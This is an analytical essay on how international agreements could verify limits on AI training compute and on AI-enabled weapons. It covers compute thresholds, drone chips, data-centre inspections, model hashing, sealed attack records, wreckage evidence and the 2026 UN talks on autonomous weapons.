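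Scher and Thiergart instead take their definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which would exclude today's Jetsons. They do not settle on a minimum cluster size, but warn that inspectors may have to watch clusters of 5,000 chips or fewer, since a state could link twenty such clusters for one training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and leaves the limits for treaty negotiators to set.

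### How many drones equal 16 H100s?

At 8-bit precision, one H100 is about as fast as 25 Orin NX modules, so the draft's limit of 16 H100s equals about 400 modules. An army with 10,000 drones that each carry one Orin NX has the equivalent of about 400 H100s, or 25 times the limit.

Counting memory gives a much lower number of modules, because onboard chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

| Onboard chip | Number that match 16 H100s in speed | Number that match 16 H100s in memory |
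|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 959 | 160 |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 403 | 80 |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | 255 | 20 |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 61 | 10 |

A Jetson's AI units share their memory with its ordinary processor, so negotiators might decide that only part of it counts.

Read literally, the draft could cover a drone store, because 81 Orin NX drones in one shed would put AI chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory in one place. The army would have to register the chips, give 14 days' notice before moving any, and wait for approval. The draft also forbids states to destroy AI chips without supervision, a rule poorly suited to drones that destroy their own chips by flying into their targets.

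Scher and colleagues almost certainly did not intend this. Their examples of covered clusters are all data-centre equipment, such as three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Their proposed monitoring of chip production would also start with high-bandwidth memory, which large accelerators use and Jetsons do not. A working treaty would probably need an exemption for chips inside devices, and negotiators would then have to decide whether it covers a crate of spare drone computers.

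The RAND scheme has a similar problem with chip ownership, but not with chip use. Two thousand H100s have about as much computing power as 50,000 Orin NX modules, and a large army could own that many modules. If it launched 2 million drones in a year and each module ran for half an hour, the total would be a million module-hours, or about 40,000 H100-hours. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in under four months, and 2,000 H100s running for two months would do over 70 times as much.

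### Why a fleet cannot work as one cluster

The 25-to-1 conversion overstates the drones' computing power for training. About half of an Orin NX's rated speed comes from blocks built for inference, which help little in training, so one H100 equals closer to 50 modules.

Memory is another obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB. Two H100s can hold that, but it would fill eight Orin NX modules, leaving no room for the training data or the operating system.

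A smaller model fits on one module, but the modules would then spend most of their time waiting for data from each other. Suppose 10,000 modules each train a copy of a model with half a billion parameters and share their corrections after every step. A step on a million tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which the modules could finish together in under a tenth of a second at a fifth of their rated speed. Each set of corrections is about 1 GB. Sending it takes about a thousandth of a second over an H100's fastest link, 8 seconds over the module's Ethernet port, and 13 minutes over a radio link of 10 megabits a second. Even if the army connected all the drones by Ethernet, the modules would be idle about 99% of the time.

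Some newer training methods exchange results less often, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to make training across distant data centres practical, perhaps at an extra cost that a determined state would accept. But they have in mind sites that each hold thousands of linked accelerators, whereas a drone has one chip and a radio that an enemy may be jamming.

Drone batteries could not power months of training. A battery like the Mavic 3's would run a 40 W module for less than two hours, even with the motors off. The army would have to keep 10,000 modules plugged in and cabled together, drawing 400 kW, which would amount to a data centre built from unsuitable parts. The modules would cost about $10 million, while 400 H100s would cost about $12 million and train at least twice as fast.

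These limits do not make the drones any less useful as weapons, because each one uses its own chip to find its own target.

### How inspectors would find and check a data centre

Inspectors would probably start with chip accounting, comparing the accelerators that manufacturers sold to a country with those it declared. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs data for a surge in imports beyond what the declared sites need. Chip accounting is feasible for large accelerators but imperfect, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. It would be nearly useless for onboard chips, because many arrive inside finished products and a combat drone may use its chip only once.

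The next step is to look for large data centres. Satellites can photograph their substations and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect their heat. Electricity use also gives a rough count of the chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the rest of the server and the cooling, a site that draws 14 MW could hold 10,000 of them. A 10% error in that estimate is 1,000 H100s, which together match the speed of 25,000 Orin NX modules. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. The chips in a fleet of 10,000 drones would draw 400 kW if all were switched on at once, but that power would come from batteries spread along a front, and the drones' motors would give off far more heat than the chips.

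Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is doing. In the scheme by Baker and colleagues, the Prover declares every large job. The Verifier reruns random pieces of those jobs on computers that both sides trust and checks whether the results match. Devices on the network cables record samples of the traffic between servers, which should fit the declared work. Power meters help show whether the chips did more than the Prover admits. Security features in the chips could also sign a record of each job, although current chips are probably not secure enough for that.

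The Verifier then adds up the chip-hours. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the declared jobs account for 95% of them. The gap of 36,000 chip-hours could be measurement error or a hidden job. At a realistic speed, it amounts to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 60 times as much, so hiding a run of that size in the gap would take about five years. But a team could use one month's gap to train the drone vehicle detector from the earlier examples almost 29,000 times.

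None of these checks works well on a drone in use. There is no traffic between chips to record, nobody could fit a trusted meter to every drone, and any log on board is likely to be lost when the drone explodes.

Verifiers could also get evidence from the hundreds of people who work on a large model, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, excluding the staff who build and maintain the data centres. A few engineers can train a guidance model, and they have no violation to report if the treaty permits small models. Thousands of soldiers may know how well a drone works, but few of them know how its software was trained.

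Finally, inspectors can visit a suspicious site. Under the draft treaty, the host would have to let them in within 24 hours, but no state would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Every member of the treaty's governing council would have to consent to each one. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Even with full cooperation, 20 visits would cover very few of a large army's depots and vehicle parks.

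Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking another state's clusters of different sizes. The ratings are their judgements, since nobody has yet run a verification regime like this.

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | No | No | No | No |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No | No |
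| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No |
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | No |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | No |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | No |

As clusters get smaller, the methods that work from a distance fail first. At 16 H100s, the remaining methods depend on paperwork and people, and Scher and colleagues expect that registering clusters of that size would continue into the treaty's second year. They do not expect states ever to register single H100s.

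### Why the limits are high

Ordinary people own a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100 accelerators. To verify how a state uses a few dozen accelerators, inspectors would also have to make sure nobody had secretly collected 100 gaming cards. That would mean watching shops, homes and universities.

The second problem is that measurement error can hide small violations. A lower limit would require more sensors and more intrusive checks, and would still cause more false alarms.

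High limits are also easier for governments to accept. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in leaving small-scale computing alone, because doing so limits how far a government can pry. Armed forces have their own objections. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive military sites, although other states might think this unfair.

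The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Sixteen would take about a week to reach the draft's threshold for monitoring training, and two years to reach its threshold for banning it. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8.

If training kept becoming three times more efficient each year, after three years inspectors would have to cut the limit to 0.6 of an H100, or about 15 Orin NX modules, to provide the same protection. If the draft's restrictions on research failed to prevent these gains, the limit would cover robots and gaming computers, and governments would have to either monitor those or give up that protection.

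### Four cases near the boundary

The table applies both proposals to computers that are neither ordinary data centres nor small drones.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Draft treaty (more than 16) | RAND scheme (thousands for months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with 24 H100s at a military base | 24 | Covered, but hard to find | Not covered alone |
| Command vehicle with two H100s | 2 | Not covered alone | Not covered |
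| Twelve Chinese computing satellites | About 4.5 | Not covered | Not covered |
| One million cars with Thor-class chips | About 260,000 | Covered where enough cars park together, if read literally | Covered only if one organisation controls the chips |

**The container** is the only one of the four that the draft clearly covers. Two eight-chip H100 servers are within the limit, but three exceed it, and so does a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. The army would have to declare the container, keep it where inspectors could reach it, and normally give two weeks' notice before moving it. Armies move their headquarters to avoid being hit, so they would probably rely heavily on the draft's exception for emergency moves.

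An undeclared container would be hard to find because it draws about 34 kW with cooling, which would not stand out at a base. Inspectors would depend on sales records and informants. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities for similar reasons. The RAND scheme would not cover the container unless the army had about 80 more like it.

The army could declare the container and still use it to rank targets without breaking any rule, because the draft restricts training but allows owners to keep running existing models.

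The command vehicle falls below both limits. Nine of these vehicles parked in one yard hold 18 H100s, which exceeds the draft's limit. If one drives away, the remaining 16 chips are allowed again, even though the army has as much computing power as before. A rule based on location therefore works badly for hardware that moves.

**The satellites** are easy to count but very hard to inspect. China launched the twelve in May 2025 as the start of a planned network of about 2,800. Each is rated at 744 trillion operations a second, and their laser links carry up to 100 gigabits a second, four times the draft's threshold for a networked cluster. If the rating is for dense 8-bit arithmetic, the network would exceed 16 H100-equivalents with its 43rd satellite. Other states track objects of this size in orbit, and solar panel area limits how much computing each one can do. Sixteen H100s would need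 nearly 30 square metres of panels in full sunlight for the chips alone. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, but they can't readily reach a satellite in orbit, so the practical time to inspect its hardware is before launch.

**The cars** have by far the most computing power. A Thor-class chip has about a quarter of an H100's speed, so 62 cars in a dealer's yard would exceed the draft's limit if negotiators took it literally. A million cars have more computing power than most data centres, but they belong to many owners and connect through mobile networks, which makes them nearly useless for training a large model. They could still run models, and Elon Musk suggested in 2025 that Tesla could use its idle cars for this. If a carmaker did so on a large scale, Baker and colleagues' definition might cover it,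 because one company would control the chips.

The draft allows special treatment for self-driving vehicles, but that provision covers training runs rather than the computers in the cars. Negotiators would almost certainly exempt the cars themselves. It would then be hard to control similar chips in armoured vehicles and drones, because an inspector cannot tell from a module whether it will go into a taxi or a weapon.

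### Does missing weapons count as a failure?

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. Their draft permits and even encourages AI for specific applications, including robots for particular tasks. Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with frontier models and their mass deployment, which might help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or lead to a loss of human control. A model that recognises trucks poses neither risk, so a regime that caught every large training run but no drones would still do what its designers wanted.

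Verification built around data centres would let states learn of each other's military clusters and their size, such as the one at China's National University of Defense Technology, and check that nobody was training a forbidden model on them. It would not restrict drone guidance or stop armies from using large models for planning and targeting on declared computers, so it would be a failure if governments presented it as a limit on military AI in general.

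Leaving weapons out might also make an agreement easier to reach. Generals who would never let foreign inspectors into a drone depot might accept meters in a few data centres. They would probably be less willing if they expected their advantage to come from better frontier models, because their state would then give up far more by signing than one that relies on cheap drones.

Arms control has previously left out weapons activity that countries could not verify. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout from American and Soviet testing, but the two countries then carried out more tests underground than they had in total before signing it.

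## Could an agreement verify the AI inside a weapon?

Inspectors could verify some physical facts about a weapon, such as whether any wire connects its AI computer to its missile release. No existing method would let them confirm that a drone's software leaves the choice of target to a person. An army can replace the software in seconds, and the details that would prove compliance could often help an enemy defeat the weapon.

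In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are rated "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Rules on data-centre computing are rated "no" today and "yes" after five years. The rating for weapons is slightly higher today, presumably because inspectors can already examine wiring and chips, while most of the equipment for checking data centres does not exist yet.

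The report considers four approaches: separating the AI from the trigger, limiting the weapon's computer, checking which model is on it, and keeping sealed records of attacks. Much of this builds on two earlier proposals. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) sets out a design for the sealed records, made for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a CSET paper, describes ways to inspect a weapon without seeing all of it.

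### What missile inspectors could measure

A physical signal can make an agreement much easier to verify, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and had scrapped 2,692 by 1991. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one and travelled in a similar canister. Plutonium in the warheads gave off neutrons that passed through the canister's wall, so inspectors could tell which missile was inside from the pattern of neutrons at several points along the outside.

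Nobody can stop a warhead from emitting neutrons, and replacing one type of missile with another takes heavy equipment. The measurement also revealed few secrets, because a neutron count is no help in working out how to shoot a missile down.

A drone's software has no comparable signature. Two drones could have the same camera and chip, but only one might need its pilot to confirm a target before it attacks. The difference might be one line of code that checks whether the pilot has pressed a button. Gubrud and Altmann compare the change to throwing a switch, and think it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no option to attack without confirmation.

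An inspector looking for that line would have to read the code, which would reveal far more than whether the line is there. A list of target types, like the one in the readable modules from Zaporizhzhia, would help an enemy decide what to disguise, and the size of the smallest object the software can recognise would show how close the drone must come. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures.

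The same worry affects diplomacy. In February 2026, officials met in La Coruña, Spain, to turn agreed principles on military AI into action. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) discusses the summit and attributes the lack of agreement to this worry.

A trusted machine could in theory examine a weapon's design and report only whether the design complied with the agreement. Harack and colleagues consider this possible but speculative. Both sides would have to believe that the machine's reports were accurate and that it leaked nothing else, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

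### Keeping the AI away from the trigger

A state could let a neutral inspector confirm that a weapon's AI cannot fire it. Mittelsteadt's version divides the weapon into two kinds of zone. Inspectors may read the code and trace the wiring in a "verification zone", such as the system that releases a missile. Everything else is a "quarantine zone", which stays secret, and inspectors assume that it contains AI. A short program called a checkpoint stands between the zones and accepts commands only from approved sources. It could let navigation software send coordinates to the missile but not an order to fire.

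Suppose a large drone carries two missiles under its wings. An inspector opens one panel, sees that the release circuit takes commands only from the checkpoint, and reads the checkpoint's code, which requires a signed command from the pilot's console. The inspector never sees the camera software or the fuel system. Mittelsteadt admits that few current weapons have parts separated this clearly, so states would have to introduce the separation gradually as they design new ones.

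This approach does not suit small attack drones. They explode on impact, so any software that can steer one can also attack with it. An agreement could require a fuse that arms only after a signed command from the pilot. But a pilot who expects jamming must send that command before the drone loses contact, and the software could then steer the armed drone into anything.

The command might also come from a computer rather than a person at the other end of the radio link. Harack and colleagues think the restriction would still have some value, since a weapon that needs a remote command must stay in contact. Armies would resist it because that need for contact would bring back the weakness to jamming that they had paid to remove.

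A mechanic could add the missing wire after the inspector leaves. Repeat visits, informants or a captured weapon might reveal the change. Rewiring thousands of drones would also take far more work than changing their software.

### Making the computer too weak

Inspectors could instead check that a weapon lacks the processing speed, memory or electricity to operate by itself. They would not need to read any code, and they could examine a chip without learning much about the software that runs on it.

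The trouble is that a detector needs very little computing power. YOLOv8s, the detector in the earlier examples, takes just under 1 trillion operations a second, and a drone can manage with much less. The smallest model in the same family, YOLOv8n, needs 8.7 billion operations for an image 640 pixels square, or about 2.2 billion for one 320 pixels square. A Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer from 2019 with no AI unit, can do roughly 50 billion operations a second. At a fifth of that speed, it could search four of the smaller images every second. If the camera has a 60-degree view, a fuel tank 10 metres long and 200 metres away would be about 14 pixels across in one of these images, which is probably enough to recognise it.

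An agreement that allowed pilots to lock on to a target would have to allow enough computing for tracking, and a limit on computing probably couldn't allow that while preventing the drone from finding targets without the pilot. Detection takes more computing than tracking, but a drone can run its detector just once a second and track whatever it finds in between. At that rate the detector needs only 2.2 billion operations a second, which a chip fast enough for tracking can probably handle.

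Memory and power limits fail for similar reasons. Stored as 8-bit numbers, YOLOv8n takes up about 3 MB, half as much as one uncompressed high-definition frame, so a drone that can hold one such frame in memory can also hold the model. A 5 W computer uses so little power compared with the motors that no practical battery limit would exclude it.

Mittelsteadt suggested a quicker check, in which inspectors look for chips designed for AI. At the time, the consultancy McKinsey expected specialised chips to power 70% of AI systems within five years. Mittelsteadt conceded that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, which is a serious gap because small drones now do so much fighting. The check can also give false alarms, since even the RK3588 tablet processor contains an AI unit. An inspector who finds such a unit learns very little about what the drone does.

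Hardware limits could be more useful against large models. A 1 GB memory limit, for example, would keep an 8-billion-parameter language model off a drone. This might prevent weapons from acting on open-ended orders such as "attack anything that looks important". But the limit would still allow a 300-million-parameter model, which needs about 150 MB, and developers keep making small models more capable.

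### Checking which model is on the weapon

States could also approve particular software and then confirm that each weapon carries it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one of a detector's 11 million parameters gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, so a foreign inspector can keep the hash without learning any secrets.

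In a simple version, both states watch a test of the software in a secure building and record the software's hash. An inspector later visits a depot, picks drones at random and calculates the hash of the software on each. If 5% of a large fleet carries different software, checking 59 drones gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such drone, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is about 0.05. If 1% does, the inspector needs to check 299. Either number is manageable, even for an army with a million drones.

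But an inspection's result is out of date as soon as somebody loads new software, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. YOLOv8s takes up about 11 MB, which a USB cable can transfer in under a second. Allowing a minute per drone, ten technicians could change the software on 10,000 drones in 17 hours. Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who held that effective verification should catch an important violation in time to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. A depot visit every few months can't do that if an army can change the software on its whole fleet in less than a day.

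Banning updates would solve this, but no army at war would accept a ban, because its models could not adapt to the enemy's new decoys. If inspectors instead had to approve each update, an army that updated 1,000 specialised detectors every week would give them 52,000 versions a year to check. Inspections would also slow down whichever side needed the update more urgently.

Special hardware could make unauthorised changes harder. Harack and colleagues describe several designs:

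- The chip calculates the hash of whatever it is running and signs the result with a secret key, so the weapon cannot simply report the approved hash while using another model.
- The chip runs a model only if it has a licence for it, and the states issue licences together.
- The chip and model are permanently paired, so the model works on no other chip and the chip runs no other model. This rules out updates entirely.

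None of these is ready for weapons. The least speculative design combines the signed hash with encryption. Technicians load the approved model in a building that both states have checked, and the chip encrypts it with a key derived from tiny differences from the chip's own manufacture. Opening the chip destroys the key, so neither an inspector nor an enemy with the wreckage can copy the model, though an inspector could still compare hashes. Harack and colleagues think several years of focused work might produce such hardware, but they are very unsure that it is feasible.

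Even perfect hardware would leave two gaps. An army could hide a second, unregistered computer in the drone, so inspectors would have to examine the whole drone, not only the declared chip. Approving the model may also achieve little, because a drone can use the same tank detector to show tanks to a pilot or to attack them. Inspectors would need to approve all the software that acts on the detector's output, and that software contains many of an army's secrets.

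Mittelsteadt proposed a way to watch for changes between visits. Computers give off faint radio waves, known as Van Eck radiation, as they work. A sensor attached to the drone could learn the normal pattern and report any unfamiliar one. Researchers funded by the US defence agency DARPA detected malicious software this way more than 99% of the time. But a replacement detector may be harder to notice than malicious software. If it has the same structure and different parameters, the chip carries out the same steps in the same order, and the pattern may barely change. Nearby radar and jammers would also disturb the readings, and Mittelsteadt notes that ageing circuits alter the pattern.

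### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann accept that inspectors cannot prove what a weapon is capable of, so they try to prove what it did during an attack. Their record of the attack starts at the pilot's console and includes the video the pilot saw, a second video of the pilot's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the pilot and the responsible commander. The state keeps the record, and a "glass box", a recorder with a public design, stores only the record's hash and the time.

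The console sends this hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired. Inspectors collect the hashes during routine visits. If a drone later destroys a bus, they can ask the state for the full record of that attack. The state cannot edit the video undetected, because the hash would no longer match. It would also have trouble inventing a pilot afterwards, because the command must be timestamped before the shot.

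Harack and colleagues add a way to hide how many weapons an army uses. The army could combine the hashes of a day's attack records in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. It would publish only that hash, which is 32 bytes long whether there were ten attacks or 10,000. To prove later that a particular record was among the 10,000, the army would reveal the record and 14 other hashes.

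Storage should not be a big problem for attack drones. Twenty seconds of video compressed to 2 MB a second takes up 40 MB, so recording 2 million attacks a year would need 80 terabytes. Ukraine's Delta system takes in that much within days. Harack and colleagues are more concerned about weapons that might operate alone for months, which would have to store everything themselves.

Jamming causes more difficulty. In Gubrud and Altmann's design, the hash reaches the weapon by radio just after the command. A drone that has already lost its link cannot receive the hash, and its glass box is likely to blow up with the warhead. The console would still have evidence that the pilot locked on to a truck, but not of what the drone did next. A drone that never had a pilot would leave no record at all, and inspectors could notice that the record was missing only if they could match the wreck to a registered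 weapon.

A complete record still might not settle whether an attack was lawful. Commanders must weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military gain, and software cannot reliably judge whether they did so reasonably. Human experts would have to examine the evidence, and they would learn about the army's tactics and equipment from it. A state might agree to such a review several years after a war. The delay would protect its secrets, and the prospect of a review might still deter some crimes, but other states would have less reason to trust the system while the fighting lasted.

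The chip could also enforce simple rules during flight. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers already have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them in ballistic missiles. A drone's chip could similarly block attacks outside a set area. However, the army would own the chip, so it could study the safeguard and try to remove it. Harack and colleagues also doubt that armed forces would accept weapons that might switch themselves off.

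Sealed records are arguably the most practical technical proposal, since they need no new kind of chip. In their 2014 follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argued that records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together make cheating too risky for its uncertain benefits. Harack and colleagues say the records would require only minor changes to how armies handle data. No arms agreement has adopted them, mainly because armies do not want outsiders to judge their attacks.

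### Limits that ignore the software

An agreement could restrict the number or type of weapons rather than their software. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because most have no room for a crew. Limits like this suit large aircraft and ships, which need runways and harbours that satellites can photograph. A state that declared 200 uncrewed fighters would struggle to hide another 200.

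Small drones are much harder to count. Ukraine acquired nearly 2 million in 2024, so a 10% error in an inspector's estimate would be about 200,000 drones. Workshops build them from civilian parts, and a soldier can turn a camera drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade. An army that relies on them would also have little reason to accept a ban.

States could observe each other's tests. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials, which would be hard to conceal. The missile treaty offers some support for this. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing the 9M729 missile beyond the permitted range. Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher, but American officials replied that a parked launcher could not show how far the missile flew, and based their case on intelligence about flight tests.

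Tests of small drones are far less visible. A team can evaluate a detector on recorded footage in an office, then fly the drone over any field. Russia tested its new Molniya drone in combat around Zaporizhzhia. Tests are also better at showing what a weapon can do than what it cannot. A drone that waits for its pilot's command in front of foreign observers could be running different software the next day. Observing tests is more promising for uncrewed fighters or large swarms, because they need a lot of airspace and many flights.

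Rules of use would restrict where, when and against what an army may let software choose targets. For example, they might forbid autonomous attacks on people or in cities. Other states can often see the results of a violation, but they cannot tell from a crater whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Exceptions make verification harder. Gubrud and Altmann would allow automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells when people cannot react in time, but a gun that shoots down drones by itself might also be able to fire at soldiers.

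States regularly respect some weapons bans that include no measures to check compliance, such as those on blinding lasers, bullets that expand in the body and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. This is encouraging, but armies gave up little by accepting these bans. Onboard target selection is worth far more to them, so they would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban.

Campaign groups can also do some of the checking. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, run by non-governmental organisations, is in practice the landmine treaty's verification system. A similar group could collect reports of autonomous attacks, though software is much harder to identify than a buried mine.

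### What wreckage can prove

Wreckage is the only evidence a defender can get without the attacker's permission. The defender gets the actual weapon with the software it carried that day, including any update made after an inspection. Public knowledge of the V2U and the AI-guided Molniya comes mostly from drones that crashed or that Ukraine brought down.

The most durable evidence is physical. If a drone has a camera and a computer but no antenna, modem or optical fibre, nobody could have been steering it when it struck. But, as with the V2U, a missing antenna alone does not prove that software selected the target. An agreement could require every attack drone to carry a working control link, and investigators could check wrecks for the parts, but an army could comply by fitting a cheap receiver and never using it.

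Investigators can learn much more by reading the software, but only if the maker left the memory unencrypted, as Russia did with the Molniya. Russia now has an obvious reason to start encrypting. Harack and colleagues hope that future chips could reveal a hash of the model they run, even after a crash, while keeping the model itself secret. States would have to agree to fit such chips before a war, and an army that meant to break the rules could leave them out.

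Investigators also have to convince others. The state that recovers a drone is usually the victim of the attack and has a motive to exaggerate, so a neutral laboratory would need to receive the drone's computer with a reliable record of who had handled it. Recovered drones are also not a random sample, because those that fail to explode or that air defences shoot down may be older or less capable than those that hit their targets. Because the evidence is available only after an attack, it is more useful for assigning blame than for stopping a state from building a secret stock.

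### The UN talks

Diplomats are not yet choosing between these methods. Their main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

On the night of 4–5 September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work by adopting a report that AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A United Nations transcript confirms that the group adopted it by consensus, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Turkey, for example, said that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends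 with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down", but also said that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

The next dispute was over how fast to move. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold also cites the 163 countries that backed a UN resolution on 29 October as evidence of broad support for controls.

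The convention's members met in Geneva in the week of 16 November to decide what the next round of talks should do. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

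*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), the experts' draft, has no verification clause. It doesn't provide for foreign inspections, declarations of weapons or an outside body to investigate complaints. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. States could voluntarily share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Negotiators weakened the report before adopting it in September, so they are unlikely to have added stronger checks.

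Several of the draft's rules would be hard for anyone outside the army to check. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in, even if people set the target's characteristics beforehand. The Zaporizhzhia Molniya would therefore be covered if its software chose which tank to hit, but an ordinary Molniya that follows a target its pilot has locked on to probably would not be. Both versions could use the same computer, so another state would have to examine the software to know which version was in a warehouse.

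Harack and colleagues observed in 2025 that the international debate had shifted from technical limits towards keeping weapons within a responsible human chain of command. A government can support its claim to have such a chain of command with written orders, training records and the names of commanders, but none of these would let a foreign inspector determine what software is on a drone.
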